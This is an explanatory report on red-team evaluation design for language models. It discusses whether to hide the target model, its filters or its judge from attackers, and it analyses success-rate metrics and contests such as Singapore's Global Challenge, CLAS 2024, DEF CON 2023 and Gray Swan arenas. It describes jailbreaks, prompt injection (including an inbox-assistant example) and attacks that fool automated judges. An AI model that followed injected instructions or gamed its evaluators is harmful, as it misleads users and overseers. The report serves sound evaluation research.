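# Should red-team evaluations keep the target model secret from attackers?

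## What can be hidden from a red team

In a red-team evaluation, attackers try to make a system fail so that its owners can measure or improve its resistance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines AI red teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", including unforeseen behaviour. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use these tests before and after release.

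The target is the system under attack, which usually includes more than the model. Developers add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words) and filters that screen inputs or outputs. Two different targets can therefore use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity for the general public, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers. An attack that fails on Fable might work on Mythos only because their safeguards differ.

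Whoever organises a test has to decide how much to tell the attackers, and this report is about secrecy from them. Companies also run surprise exercises in which their own security staff do not know an attack is coming, but those measure how alert the defenders are and raise different questions.

### Who attacks, and how

Some attackers are members of the public. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online Arena where people try to break AI models for prize money. Its October 2026 contest offered $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Every model on the public site has guardrails. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without guardrails.

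Other attackers are programs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI built a program called GPT-Red to attack its own models and harden them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign that made hundreds of thousands of attempts against two named Anthropic models, across 7,826 harmful tasks.

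Most of these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, an assistant sorting a person's inbox might follow a line in a marketing email and mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read.

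### Counting successes

Organisers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either a share of attempts or a share of harmful tasks.

The same attacks on the same target can give different success rates, depending on how they are counted. Suppose attackers make twenty attempts at each of ten harmful tasks, and eight of the 200 attempts work, spread across three tasks. The success rate per attempt is 8 out of 200, or 4%. The rate per task, counting a task as a success if any attempt at it works, is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If only the first attempt at each task counts, and one of those ten worked, the rate is 10%.

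Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published jailbreak success rates generally give the share of tasks, not tries, that succeed, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per task. If one try at a task works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *K* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries, which is how many an earlier study allowed its own method on each task. That study reported 89% success for its method and 31% for a rival that had only one try per task.

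Real targets do not follow the formula exactly. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 98% by the 20th. Presumably injections succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

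An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prompt-injection contest on the Arena in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. Participants could watch how the model responded and then choose which attacks to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. A comparison between a secret-target test and an open one has to use the same counting rule and the same number of tries, or the effect of extra tries will look like an effect of disclosure.

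### Who decides that an attack worked

A red team needs some way to judge whether an output counts as a successful attack. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or another language model with a set of instructions. Dziemian and colleagues mostly used two judges together. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final message concealed that action from the user.

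The choice of judge can change a result substantially. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on identical outputs from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. On the same 520 Llama-3 responses, one classifier counted 1.9% as successes, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under the first classifier and less safe under the second, while the human labels showed little difference between the two models. The judges disagreed partly because they defined harm differently, since one had no category for misinformation, and partly because of errors, since that same judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

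A judge can also bias a comparison between two targets when it is equally accurate on both. Let *a* be the true share of attacks that work, *t* the share of real successes the judge catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured success rate is then *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems truly work and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of missed successes and wrongly counted failures on each system.

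*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. Yet 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed did not define harmfulness.

### Five things to hold back

An organiser can hide at least five things, and hiding one does not hide the rest.

- **The name.** Attackers may not know which model they face. A name gives them no new access, but it lets them look up everything that others have published about that model.
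- **The chance to query.** Attackers may be unable to send the target anything while they prepare. They then work on a surrogate model, one they can use freely, and hope for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the target.
- **The weights.** With them, attackers can calculate how each change to an input would shift the model's output. Without them, attackers have at most black-box access: they send inputs and see outputs.
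- **The filters and instructions.** Attackers who know these can build an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence in place.
- **The judge.** Attackers who can consult the judge may learn to satisfy it without causing the harm it is meant to detect.

Contests hide different combinations of these details. Dziemian and colleagues scrambled the names of 13 models separately for each participant and withheld the full definitions of the agent's tools, but hid little else. Participants could query every model, read the conversation leading up to the attack and see the exact action they had to trigger.

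Hiding the judge may achieve less than it seems to, because attackers can use a similar model in its place. In the study that allowed 392 tries, the attackers picked their best response with a scoring model trained the same way as the judge but on different data. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran that kind of experiment, using such a model instead of the judge itself lowered the success rate only modestly.

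Standard terms describe part of what can be hidden from a red team. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system; black-box, where the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to query it; and grey-box, which covers everything between. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) divide black-box access further by whether attackers see the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only its final text. These scales describe access and technical knowledge, and a product name doesn't fit well under either, which is one reason arguments about secret targets go wrong.

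### One target under four designs

The usual designs run from the most secret to the most open.

| Design | What attackers know about the target | What they can do while preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out target | Usually the task and the rules, sometimes the general type of system | Build attacks on surrogate models, then hand them in for scoring |
| Anonymised target | A label in place of the name, plus whatever its replies give away | Query it, read the replies, revise and try again |
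| Disclosed target | Its identity and its defences | Query it, study published work on it and design adaptive attacks |
| White-box access | Its weights and internal workings, usually with its identity | Inspect the model, calculate promising changes to an input and test them privately |

Larch is an imaginary assistant that a bank is about to offer its customers. It consists of a language model, a system prompt that forbids it to discuss other people's accounts, and a filter that checks each reply. The bank wants to know whether an outsider could make Larch leak account details.

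In a held-out test, the bank gives entrants three public models to practise on but no access to Larch. After a month, they send in their fifty best attacks, and the bank runs each one on Larch once. If few succeed, the bank learns that attacks built on other models seldom carry over to its product, but it learns little about what a customer could do with a whole evening to keep trying. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a 2026 computer-vision contest with this structure, which used a known model in its first phase and a hidden one in its second.

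Now the bank opens a chat window labelled "Model 7", where entrants can talk to Larch as much as they like. When a reply breaks off halfway, they may suspect a filter and change their approach. They may also start to guess which company made the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Arena contest that was anonymised in this way, with 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes.

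In a disclosed test, the bank tells entrants that the target is Larch, names the underlying model, and explains the system prompt and filter. Entrants can then attack the filter immediately instead of spending their first hours finding out what defenses Larch has. If their attacks still fail, the bank can't attribute that to their ignorance of the system.

With white-box access, entrants receive the weights and can use their own machines to search for weak points. But if the bank hands over the model without the filter, they attack a different target, and their success rate does not describe Larch as customers will use it. Testing a model without its filter still has uses. Anthropic gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

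The bank could truthfully say that it kept the target secret in both the held-out test and the anonymised one. It could say much the same of a test between the anonymised and disclosed designs, in which it named Larch but didn't mention the filter. The headline "secret target resists 97% of attacks" would fit any of the three tests, though the result would mean something different in each.

### What the test is for

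How much secrecy makes sense depends on what the organiser wants to learn. One purpose is to rank attack methods, as researchers do to show that a new jailbreak beats the old ones. The comparison then has to be fair to every method, and often it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and put them to one of the study's safest models, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreak. They asked each one 50 times at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

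Ranking models is a separate task that requires attackers to try equally hard on every model. Oathout and colleagues, for example, gave several models 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. They found violations on 44% of the prompts for the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and on less than 1% for each of the two best closed models.

A developer may instead want to check a defence before relying on it. The strongest possible attack then matters more than the average one. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

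Another purpose of red teaming is to find flaws to fix, which is the job OpenAI gave to GPT-Red. This doesn't require a success rate, since one reproducible failure is enough to start work on a repair. A single contest can serve more than one purpose. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, ranked the 13 models and also passed successful attacks to the companies that make them. But the design that ranks models most fairly may not find the most flaws.

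People who design and study these tests hold four positions on how much to tell attackers:

- Organisers should score attacks on a held-out target, which attackers could not query while they developed them.
- Organisers should let attackers query the target freely and hide only its name.
- Organisers should tell attackers everything about the target and its defences, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when its enemies know everything about it except the key.
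- Organisers should give attackers what real ones would have, as set out in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do.

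## The case for a target that attackers never query

People who announce a new jailbreak method usually mean that it works on language models in general, but their evidence comes from the few models they practised on. Over weeks of trial and error, they keep whatever works on those models and drop the rest. Some of what they keep will depend on a quirk in how one company trained one model. In a 2024 contest in Singapore, one team found strings of text that helped to break Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, but the same strings brought no breakthrough against the larger Llama-2-13b (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1*).

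If the team had tested only the smaller model, it could have published an accurate success rate that still misled anyone planning to use the method on other models. The problem is overfitting, in which attackers tune an attack so closely to known models that it fails on others.

Attackers can't tune an attack to the quirks of a held-out target, a model they have never tried it on, so success there is evidence that the attack exploits something many models share. This matters to testers because developers replace their models every few months, and testers want attacks that will still work on the next one.

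### How a test set wears out

The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers set some data aside before they train a program. This test set, or holdout, stands in for all the cases the program will handle later. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the holdout gives an accurate estimate only if the program is independent of it. Contests break that condition because a team submits a program, sees its score on the holdout, keeps the changes that raised the score and submits again. After enough rounds, the leaderboard score can keep rising while the program gets no better at the task.

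Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that using a holdout just twice can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a coin-flip label, and kept half of the records as a holdout. No program can predict a coin flip more than 50% of the time. Their imaginary analyst looked for numbers that seemed to correlate with the label in the training half, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the numbers.

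A contestant can even climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the contestant submits *k* random lists of yes-or-no answers, discards those that get fewer than half right, and takes the majority answer among the rest for each item. Every surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so their majority agrees more often still. With *n* items in the test set, the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions double it. On items outside the test set, the final list is no better than guessing.

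Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives contestants a new score only when it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error then depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions, which grows far more slowly than the square root.

Jailbreak contests have used cruder limits on submissions. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) let entrants submit attacks on a development model five times a day from 26 July. On 1 November the organisers switched to a different model and allowed five submissions in total. A team that used its full allowance would have made about 490 submissions in the first phase. By the square-root rule, under which the possible distortion of a score grows with the square root of the number of submissions, 490 submissions could distort a score about ten times as much as five.

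### Less wear than the theory allows

Hardt wrote in 2015 that unreliable leaderboards were common. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and others, examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found few unreliable leaderboards. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test set during the contest and uses the other part for the final ranking. A program that had overfitted would do well on the first part and worse on the second. In most contests the two scores matched closely, and where top entries showed a gap, it was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

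Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare choosing training settings by their score on the test set with choosing them by their score on separate data, as textbooks advise. On a standard image benchmark, both methods picked the same settings nearly half the time. Using the test set raised scores a little and barely changed the rankings.

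Jailbreak contests are probably a worse case than Kaggle contests, because Kaggle contestants mostly try to solve the problem, whereas an automated attack tries many variations and keeps whatever gets through, more like Blum and Hardt's cheat. The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found are also worrying, because some of them had very small test sets. One had 90 items, and another had about 4,000, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. A contest with 50 harmful tasks and one secret model has a similar weakness, because it tests many tasks on a single model.

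Organisers also have to limit how many final entries each team can have. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singapore's contest allowed each team two final entries.

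### Singapore's Global Challenge

Two government-backed bodies, AI Singapore and the CyberSG R&D Programme Office, ran the attack track of the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs from July to September 2024. It drew over 100 teams, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024).

In the first round, teams knew the 50 harmful tasks and two of the three targets, the small open models Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7B. The third target and the language model that judged the answers were secret. Each team submitted one prompt per task, which the organisers ran unchanged on all three models. During the contest, the public leaderboard showed results only for the two known models.

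The final ranking used the harmonic mean of the three success rates (the number of rates divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a team could not make up for failing on one model by excelling on another. In the organisers' example, a team succeeds on 40 of 50 tasks on Llama-2, 10 of 50 on Vicuna and 25 of 50 on the secret model. The ordinary average is 50%, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.80 + 1/0.20 + 1/0.50), or about 36%, because the poor result on Vicuna counts for more than the good one on Llama-2.

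These were the ten best teams of the first round, with success rates per task:

| Team | Llama-2 (known) | Vicuna (known) | Secret model | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 96% | 98% | 98% | 97.3% |
| ModelCrackers | 94% | 92% | 88% | 91.3% |
| ARedTeam | 88% | 84% | 90% | 87.3% |
| suibianwanwan | 82% | 84% | 86% | 84.0% |
| Safety_LLM_Astar | 84% | 84% | 80% | 82.6% |
| WangWang | 64% | 86% | 82% | 76.1% |
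| Chance | 60% | 88% | 84% | 75.1% |
| hacktech | 62% | 92% | 76% | 74.7% |
| ateam | 62% | 82% | 70% | 70.4% |
| STAIR | 68% | 72% | 62% | 67.1% |

These ten teams averaged 81.1% across the two known models and 81.6% on the secret one, and the top five finished in the same order as on the public leaderboard. Overfitting to the known models should have lowered their rates on the secret one.

The secret model changed who reached the final. The team rush_rush ranked sixth in public, with 64% on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna, but is not in the final top ten. To finish below STAIR with those scores, it must have scored 54% or less on the secret model, unless it entered different prompts or dropped out. Its attack may have worked well only on models it could query, which is the weakness a held-out target is meant to detect.

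The secrecy may still have been useful even though there was no drop. Teams whose attacks failed on the secret model were less likely to make the top ten. All the teams also knew in advance that a secret model would count, so they had good reason to build attacks that would carry over to it. Without the secret model, they might have built narrower attacks.

In the second round the finalists handed over their attack software, and the organisers ran it on 35 tasks the teams had never seen. Llama-2 was the only target the teams knew.

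| Team | Llama-2 (known) | Secret model 1 | Secret model 2 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 91% | 86% | 91% | 89.4% |
| ModelCrackers | 74% | 80% | 74% | 76.1% |
| Safety_LLM_Astar | 71% | 80% | 71% | 74.1% |
| ARedTeam | 66% | 71% | 83% | 72.7% |
| suibianwanwan | 71% | 63% | 69% | 67.4% |
| ateam | 37% | 51% | 66% | 48.7% |
| Da Best Team | 11% | 60% | 71% | 25.4% |

Six teams appear in both tables. Their average on Llama-2 fell from 84% to 69%, even though they knew the model both times. The tasks were new to them, and the organisers also capped computing power, which forced DeepAttack to cut its search from 1,000 steps to 100. Either change could explain the fall. Hiding the tasks may have lowered the attackers' scores more than hiding the models did.

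Da Best Team scored 11% on Llama-2, the model it knew, and 60% and 71% on the two it didn't, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Llama-2 was the hardest of the three targets for the weaker teams. A gap between scores on known and secret models therefore depends on both how narrowly the attackers tuned their attack and how hard each model is to attack. Scoring by harmonic mean magnified the effect. Da Best Team trailed ateam by 25% to 49% on that measure, but only by 48% to 51% on an ordinary average.

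### What 35 or 50 tasks can show

Small gaps between teams mean little, because each task was worth 2 percentage points in the first round, which had 50 tasks, and almost 3 in the second, which had 35. If the tasks are a random sample of the harmful requests that matter, a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 80%, that is 5.7 points with 50 tasks and 6.8 with 35, which gives 95% margins of about 11 and 13 points. At success rates around 80%, the gap between two teams has to reach about 16 points on 50 tasks, or 19 on 35, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

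By that standard, DeepAttack's 96%, 98% and 98% are effectively the same, since they differ by one task. On the first round's secret model, the teams in second to fifth place succeeded on between 40 and 45 of the 50 tasks, a spread that chance could also explain. Across the second round's three models, DeepAttack succeeded 94 times out of 105 and the next four teams succeeded 80, 78, 77 and 71 times, so only three successes separate second place from fourth. DeepAttack's lead is more convincing, because it had the highest rate on every model in both rounds.

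Da Best Team succeeded on 4 tasks against Llama-2 and 21 against the first secret model, a gap of about five standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Its success rates on the two secret models, 60% and 71%, differ by four tasks, or one standard error.

Comparing teams task by task would be more sensitive, because every team faced the same tasks. Blum and Hardt did this for the ten leading entries in a Kaggle contest, using 8,400 test items, and only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. If 8,400 items were too few to distinguish the other leaders from the first, 35 tasks are unlikely to distinguish close rivals. Adding tasks would also not increase the number of secret models, which was one in the first round and two in the second.

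The judging also added uncertainty. Five human reviewers rescored the top five teams to settle the prizes. Four of them gave DeepAttack between 91% and 95%, but the fifth gave it 52%, ranking it last of the five teams. Averaged across the five reviewers, DeepAttack stayed first with 85%, and Safety_LLM_Astar (84%) overtook ModelCrackers (82%) for second place.

### The argument over CLAS 2024

The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS), held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, included a track for jailbreaks (NeurIPS, *CLAS 2024*, 2024). In the track's final phase, the organisers ran each team's prompts on Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, and on a second model they did not name. The organiser Zhen Xiang confirmed in a forum post that a third model, also unnamed, did the judging (Xiang (2024), in *ABout track I evaluation*).

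Teams saw one overall score per model and an average. When a participant asked for scores on individual prompts, Xiang declined, explaining that the organisers wanted methods that generalise (Avinaash Anand K., 2024, *Evaluation Pipeline for Jailbreaking Track in Testing Phase*).

In late October, the participant xxxcs (2024) complained in *Question about Track 1* that the results depended more on luck, or on "who can guess the hidden models", than on the algorithm. xxxcs argued that teams could compare algorithms fairly if everyone could inspect the target. Xiang answered that hiding the target tested whether attacks transfer, and that hiding the judge prevented "double jailbreaking", in which an attack corrupts the judge as well as the target. Xiang added that the organisers had announced the policy before development began.

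The complaint about luck is partly right. Two attack methods might be equally good on average across all models, with each doing better on some than on others. With a single hidden target, whichever method happens to suit that model will win. Announcing the rule early makes the contest fair to its entrants, but using more hidden models would make the ranking more informative, which an early announcement doesn't do.

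Some evidence suggests that luck played a limited part. *Transferable Ensemble Black-box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yang and Fu, 2024) describes the method of a team that achieved top performance in this track. The team tested two existing attack methods, and two versions of its own method combining them, on Gemma-2B-it and the larger Gemma2-9B-it. The four ranked in the same order on both models, and the best scored 0.93 and 0.91 out of 1. But the models come from the same company, and a less closely related target might have produced a different order.

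Even without a leak, a team might correctly guess the hidden model, download it and practise on it. The target would then no longer be held out for that team. Xiang guaranteed that the organisers had not leaked the names, but a team could still have guessed them. An organiser could make guessing much less useful by altering a private copy of the model before the contest.

Both sides had a point about hiding the judge. The organisers had published the judge's instructions, and when Yang and Fu gave them to five other language models, the models' ratings were stable and closely correlated. If judges agree that well, hiding which one the organisers use adds little luck to the results. But it also gives little protection, because entrants can build a close substitute, as the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues suggested. Yang and Fu used the official instructions to guide their own search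 for attacks.

A hidden judge blocks tricks that work on one particular judge model, but not tricks that would fool any model with the same instructions. Five judges can also agree on a wrong verdict because they share a weakness. Xxxcs proposed checking the winners' code and responses instead, which would catch both kinds of trick. Singapore's organisers kept their judge secret and still had people read the leading teams' results.

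Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In reply to Xiang's post, a CLAS team reported that its results on Gemma-2B-it looked wrong. The score combined jailbreak success (weighted at 0.84) with how much of the original wording an attack kept (0.16). The team's totals looked as though the jailbreak part had been set to zero, which was the penalty for overlong prompts. Because the organisers had named the model, the team could measure its prompts with the same software and report that on average they were under the limit. A team with an odd score on the hidden model would have had much less to check it against.

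Xiang promised to release the hidden target and the judge after announcing the winners. That seems a sensible compromise, since secrecy is no longer needed once the scoring is over.

### Building on some models and scoring on others

Researchers can also use held-out models to check a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that testers can run on any model. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) started with 200 harmful requests and ran existing attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. They kept the 500 prompts that broke the most models. On ten models not used to build the set, those prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool.

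Choosing prompts by their success on known models made them work better on unknown ones, the opposite of what the overfitting argument predicts. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues used several models. A prompt that breaks four differently trained models is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one, and the benchmark grew more effective as the researchers added development models. Attackers who practise on a varied set of models may therefore get much of the protection against overfitting that a held-out target is meant to provide. But the researchers still needed a held-out target to confirm that the prompts worked on other models.

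Some of the held-out models came from the same families as the four models used to build the benchmark, but this explained very little of its success against them. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any Llama models, its success rate on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B went from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing the Gemma model lowered the rate on Gemma-2-27B from 90.2% to 88.6%.

### A low score can mislead

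Zhang and colleagues also report that more than 60% of the prompts worked on each of 13 held-out models. But in their check on model families, the prompts worked only 7% of the time on Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 that researchers had retrained to resist jailbreaks.

That 7% shows that the prompts do not work on every model, but it is much weaker evidence about how robust this model is. Nobody had adapted the prompts to it, and adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A high success rate on a held-out target is bad news for its developer, because people who had never queried the model could break it. A low rate may mean that the model is robust, or only that the attackers prepared for a different target.

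The comparison with a test set fails here because a target can matter for its own sake. A test set matters only as a sample of the cases a program will meet later, so a program that fits its quirks has learned nothing useful. But if someone spends a week tuning an attack to the quirks of Larch, the imaginary bank's assistant, and gets account details out of it, the bank has to fix the flaw even if the attack works on no other system.

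Held-out attacks are better suited to comparing models, because every model faces the same prompts. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without reusing any prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs among ten models changed order. But the prompts that succeed most often are not the best for comparison, because models look alike when nearly every prompt works on all of them. The set with the 81.8% success rate clearly separated 71% of the pairs, while a set that spread its prompts more evenly over the 200 requests succeeded 73.3% of the time and clearly separated 84%.

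Even a reliable ranking of this kind measures only resistance to attacks developed on other models, and a developer could improve its rank by blocking the techniques that work on older, smaller models. Zhang and colleagues say that their benchmark does not replace red teaming. If the bank ran all 500 prompts on Larch and most worked, it could postpone the launch that afternoon, but if none worked, it would still need to let some attackers talk to Larch.

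## The case for hiding only the model's name

Most public contests let attackers query the target but identify it only by a code name. Supporters of this compromise argue that attackers won't choose their targets by brand, that the models' results will be easier to compare, and that companies will enter models they have not yet released.

### How a famous name skews a result

If participants know which company made each model, many will attack the famous ones first. This creates selection bias, a distortion in the results caused by the choice of whom or what to test.

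Suppose a famous model and an obscure one are equally hard to break. Skilled attackers succeed on 10% of their attempts against either model, and novices on 1%. If skilled attackers make half of the attempts on the famous model but only a tenth of those on the obscure one, the success rates per attempt will be 5.5% and 1.9%. The famous model will look almost three times as vulnerable. Dividing successes by attempts doesn't correct this error, because the mix of skilled attackers and novices differs between the models.

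A model's reputation could also make it look safer than it is. If newcomers hear that a model is nearly unbreakable, they may give up after a few tries or never start. A code name prevents both effects as long as attackers can't work out which model it is.

### DEF CON 2023: secrecy as a condition of entry

The companies had their own reasons for wanting code names. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, began planning a public attack on generative models in 2022. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few companies were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. People then shared examples of its failures widely online, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw the hackers as another source of them. The organisers had decided to cancel by the end of January.

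A successful trial event in March 2023 and White House support revived the plan. By the end of the negotiations, the organisers had agreed to two further requirements, anonymising the models and waiting until six months after the conference to disclose what participants found.

It is hard to say how much the anonymity helped persuade the companies, since the White House was pressing them at the same time. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the companies needed that push, and that the organisers' final report would probably not compare their models. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told the reporter, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like." But the companies also had something to gain. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said a company can't red-team on that scale with its own staff.

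The event drew 2,244 people, who attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They produced over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics.

The analysts then had trouble interpreting the data. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints part of the organisers' report, which explains that the conversations weren't labelled by company. The companies had also supplied very different entries, from research models with little safety training to whole systems with extra layers of protection.

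ITPro Today reported the results by type of task. Judges accepted 76% of submissions aimed at faulty maths, 61% of those aimed at geographic misinformation and 45% of those aimed at legal misinformation. These figures are hard to use because they pool all eight models. All eight might have failed on about 45% of the legal submissions, which would mean the protections do nothing. The pooled figure would also be 45% if four unprotected models failed on 80% and four protected ones on 10%, which would mean the protections work well.

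Organisers can avoid this problem without naming anyone by giving each model a code in the data and recording which safeguards it had. With only eight entries, though, a description of the safeguards may identify a company. CyberScoop reported that NVIDIA's model had more protections than others and that at least one model was "naked", with few or no safeguards.

### Uneven effort without names

The UK government's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a much larger anonymised contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. The 22 models had code names such as Polaris and Orion. Several had not yet been released, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. This is the best evidence that anonymity allows more models to be tested, since a company can hardly enter an unreleased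 model under its real name without announcing it.

Gray Swan (2025) published the number of attempts on each model. These are the three models with the lowest success rates, the three with the highest, and two that joined towards the end:

| Model and code name | Attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (Polaris) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
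| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Aldebaran) | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Vulpecula) | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| OpenAI o3 (Draco), late entry | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Unnamed model (Orion), late entry | 35,350 | 1,640 | 4.64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Altair) | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large (Antares) | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Capella) | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Attackers spread their effort unevenly even though they couldn't see the models' names. The three most resistant models averaged about 109,000 attempts each, and the three least resistant about 66,000. The prizes probably explain much of this. The main leaderboard counted unique breaks, so participants gained little by breaking the same model again in the same scenario. The top five participants tied at 924 unique breaks, presumably the maximum. Croft interviewed one of them in *Agent Red-Teaming*.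 This participant had an approach to one scenario that worked on every model except the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models, and then spent several hours trying to make it work on those too.

This habit of moving on after a success changes what the success rate measures. If attacks on a model work 10% of the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another, an attacker who stops at the first success in each needs an average of 10 tries in the first and 100 in the second. That makes 2 successes in 110 tries, or 1.8%, whereas equal numbers of tries in each scenario would give 5.5%. The published rates therefore give extra weight to the scenarios each model resists best. Every model faced the same prize rules, so the gap between 1.5% and 6.5% probably reflects a real difference in resistance, but I would not conclude much from the gap between 1.47% and 1.61%.

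A code name also can't remove the unfairness caused by adding a model late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that o3's late arrival may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because attackers had spent weeks practising on the other models.

### A new name for every participant

A code name can acquire its own reputation. Each model in the 2025 results has a single code name, and Arena participants trade tactics in an online community that Croft puts at nearly 7,000 people. If someone there posts that Capella is easy to break and Polaris is hopeless, other participants can again judge the models by reputation.

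The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, avoided this by scrambling the code names separately for each participant. The model one person saw as Polaris could appear to another as Capella, so tips about a code name were useless. The menu listed the models alphabetically by code name and selected the first by default. Casual visitors often keep the default, so with a fixed order one model would have received most of their attempts. The random names spread those attempts across all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues say the rule was meant to prevent selection bias.

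The rule seems to have evened out the number of attackers per model. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's number of attackers and its attack success rate. They conclude that the differences in success rate come from the models and not from uneven attention.

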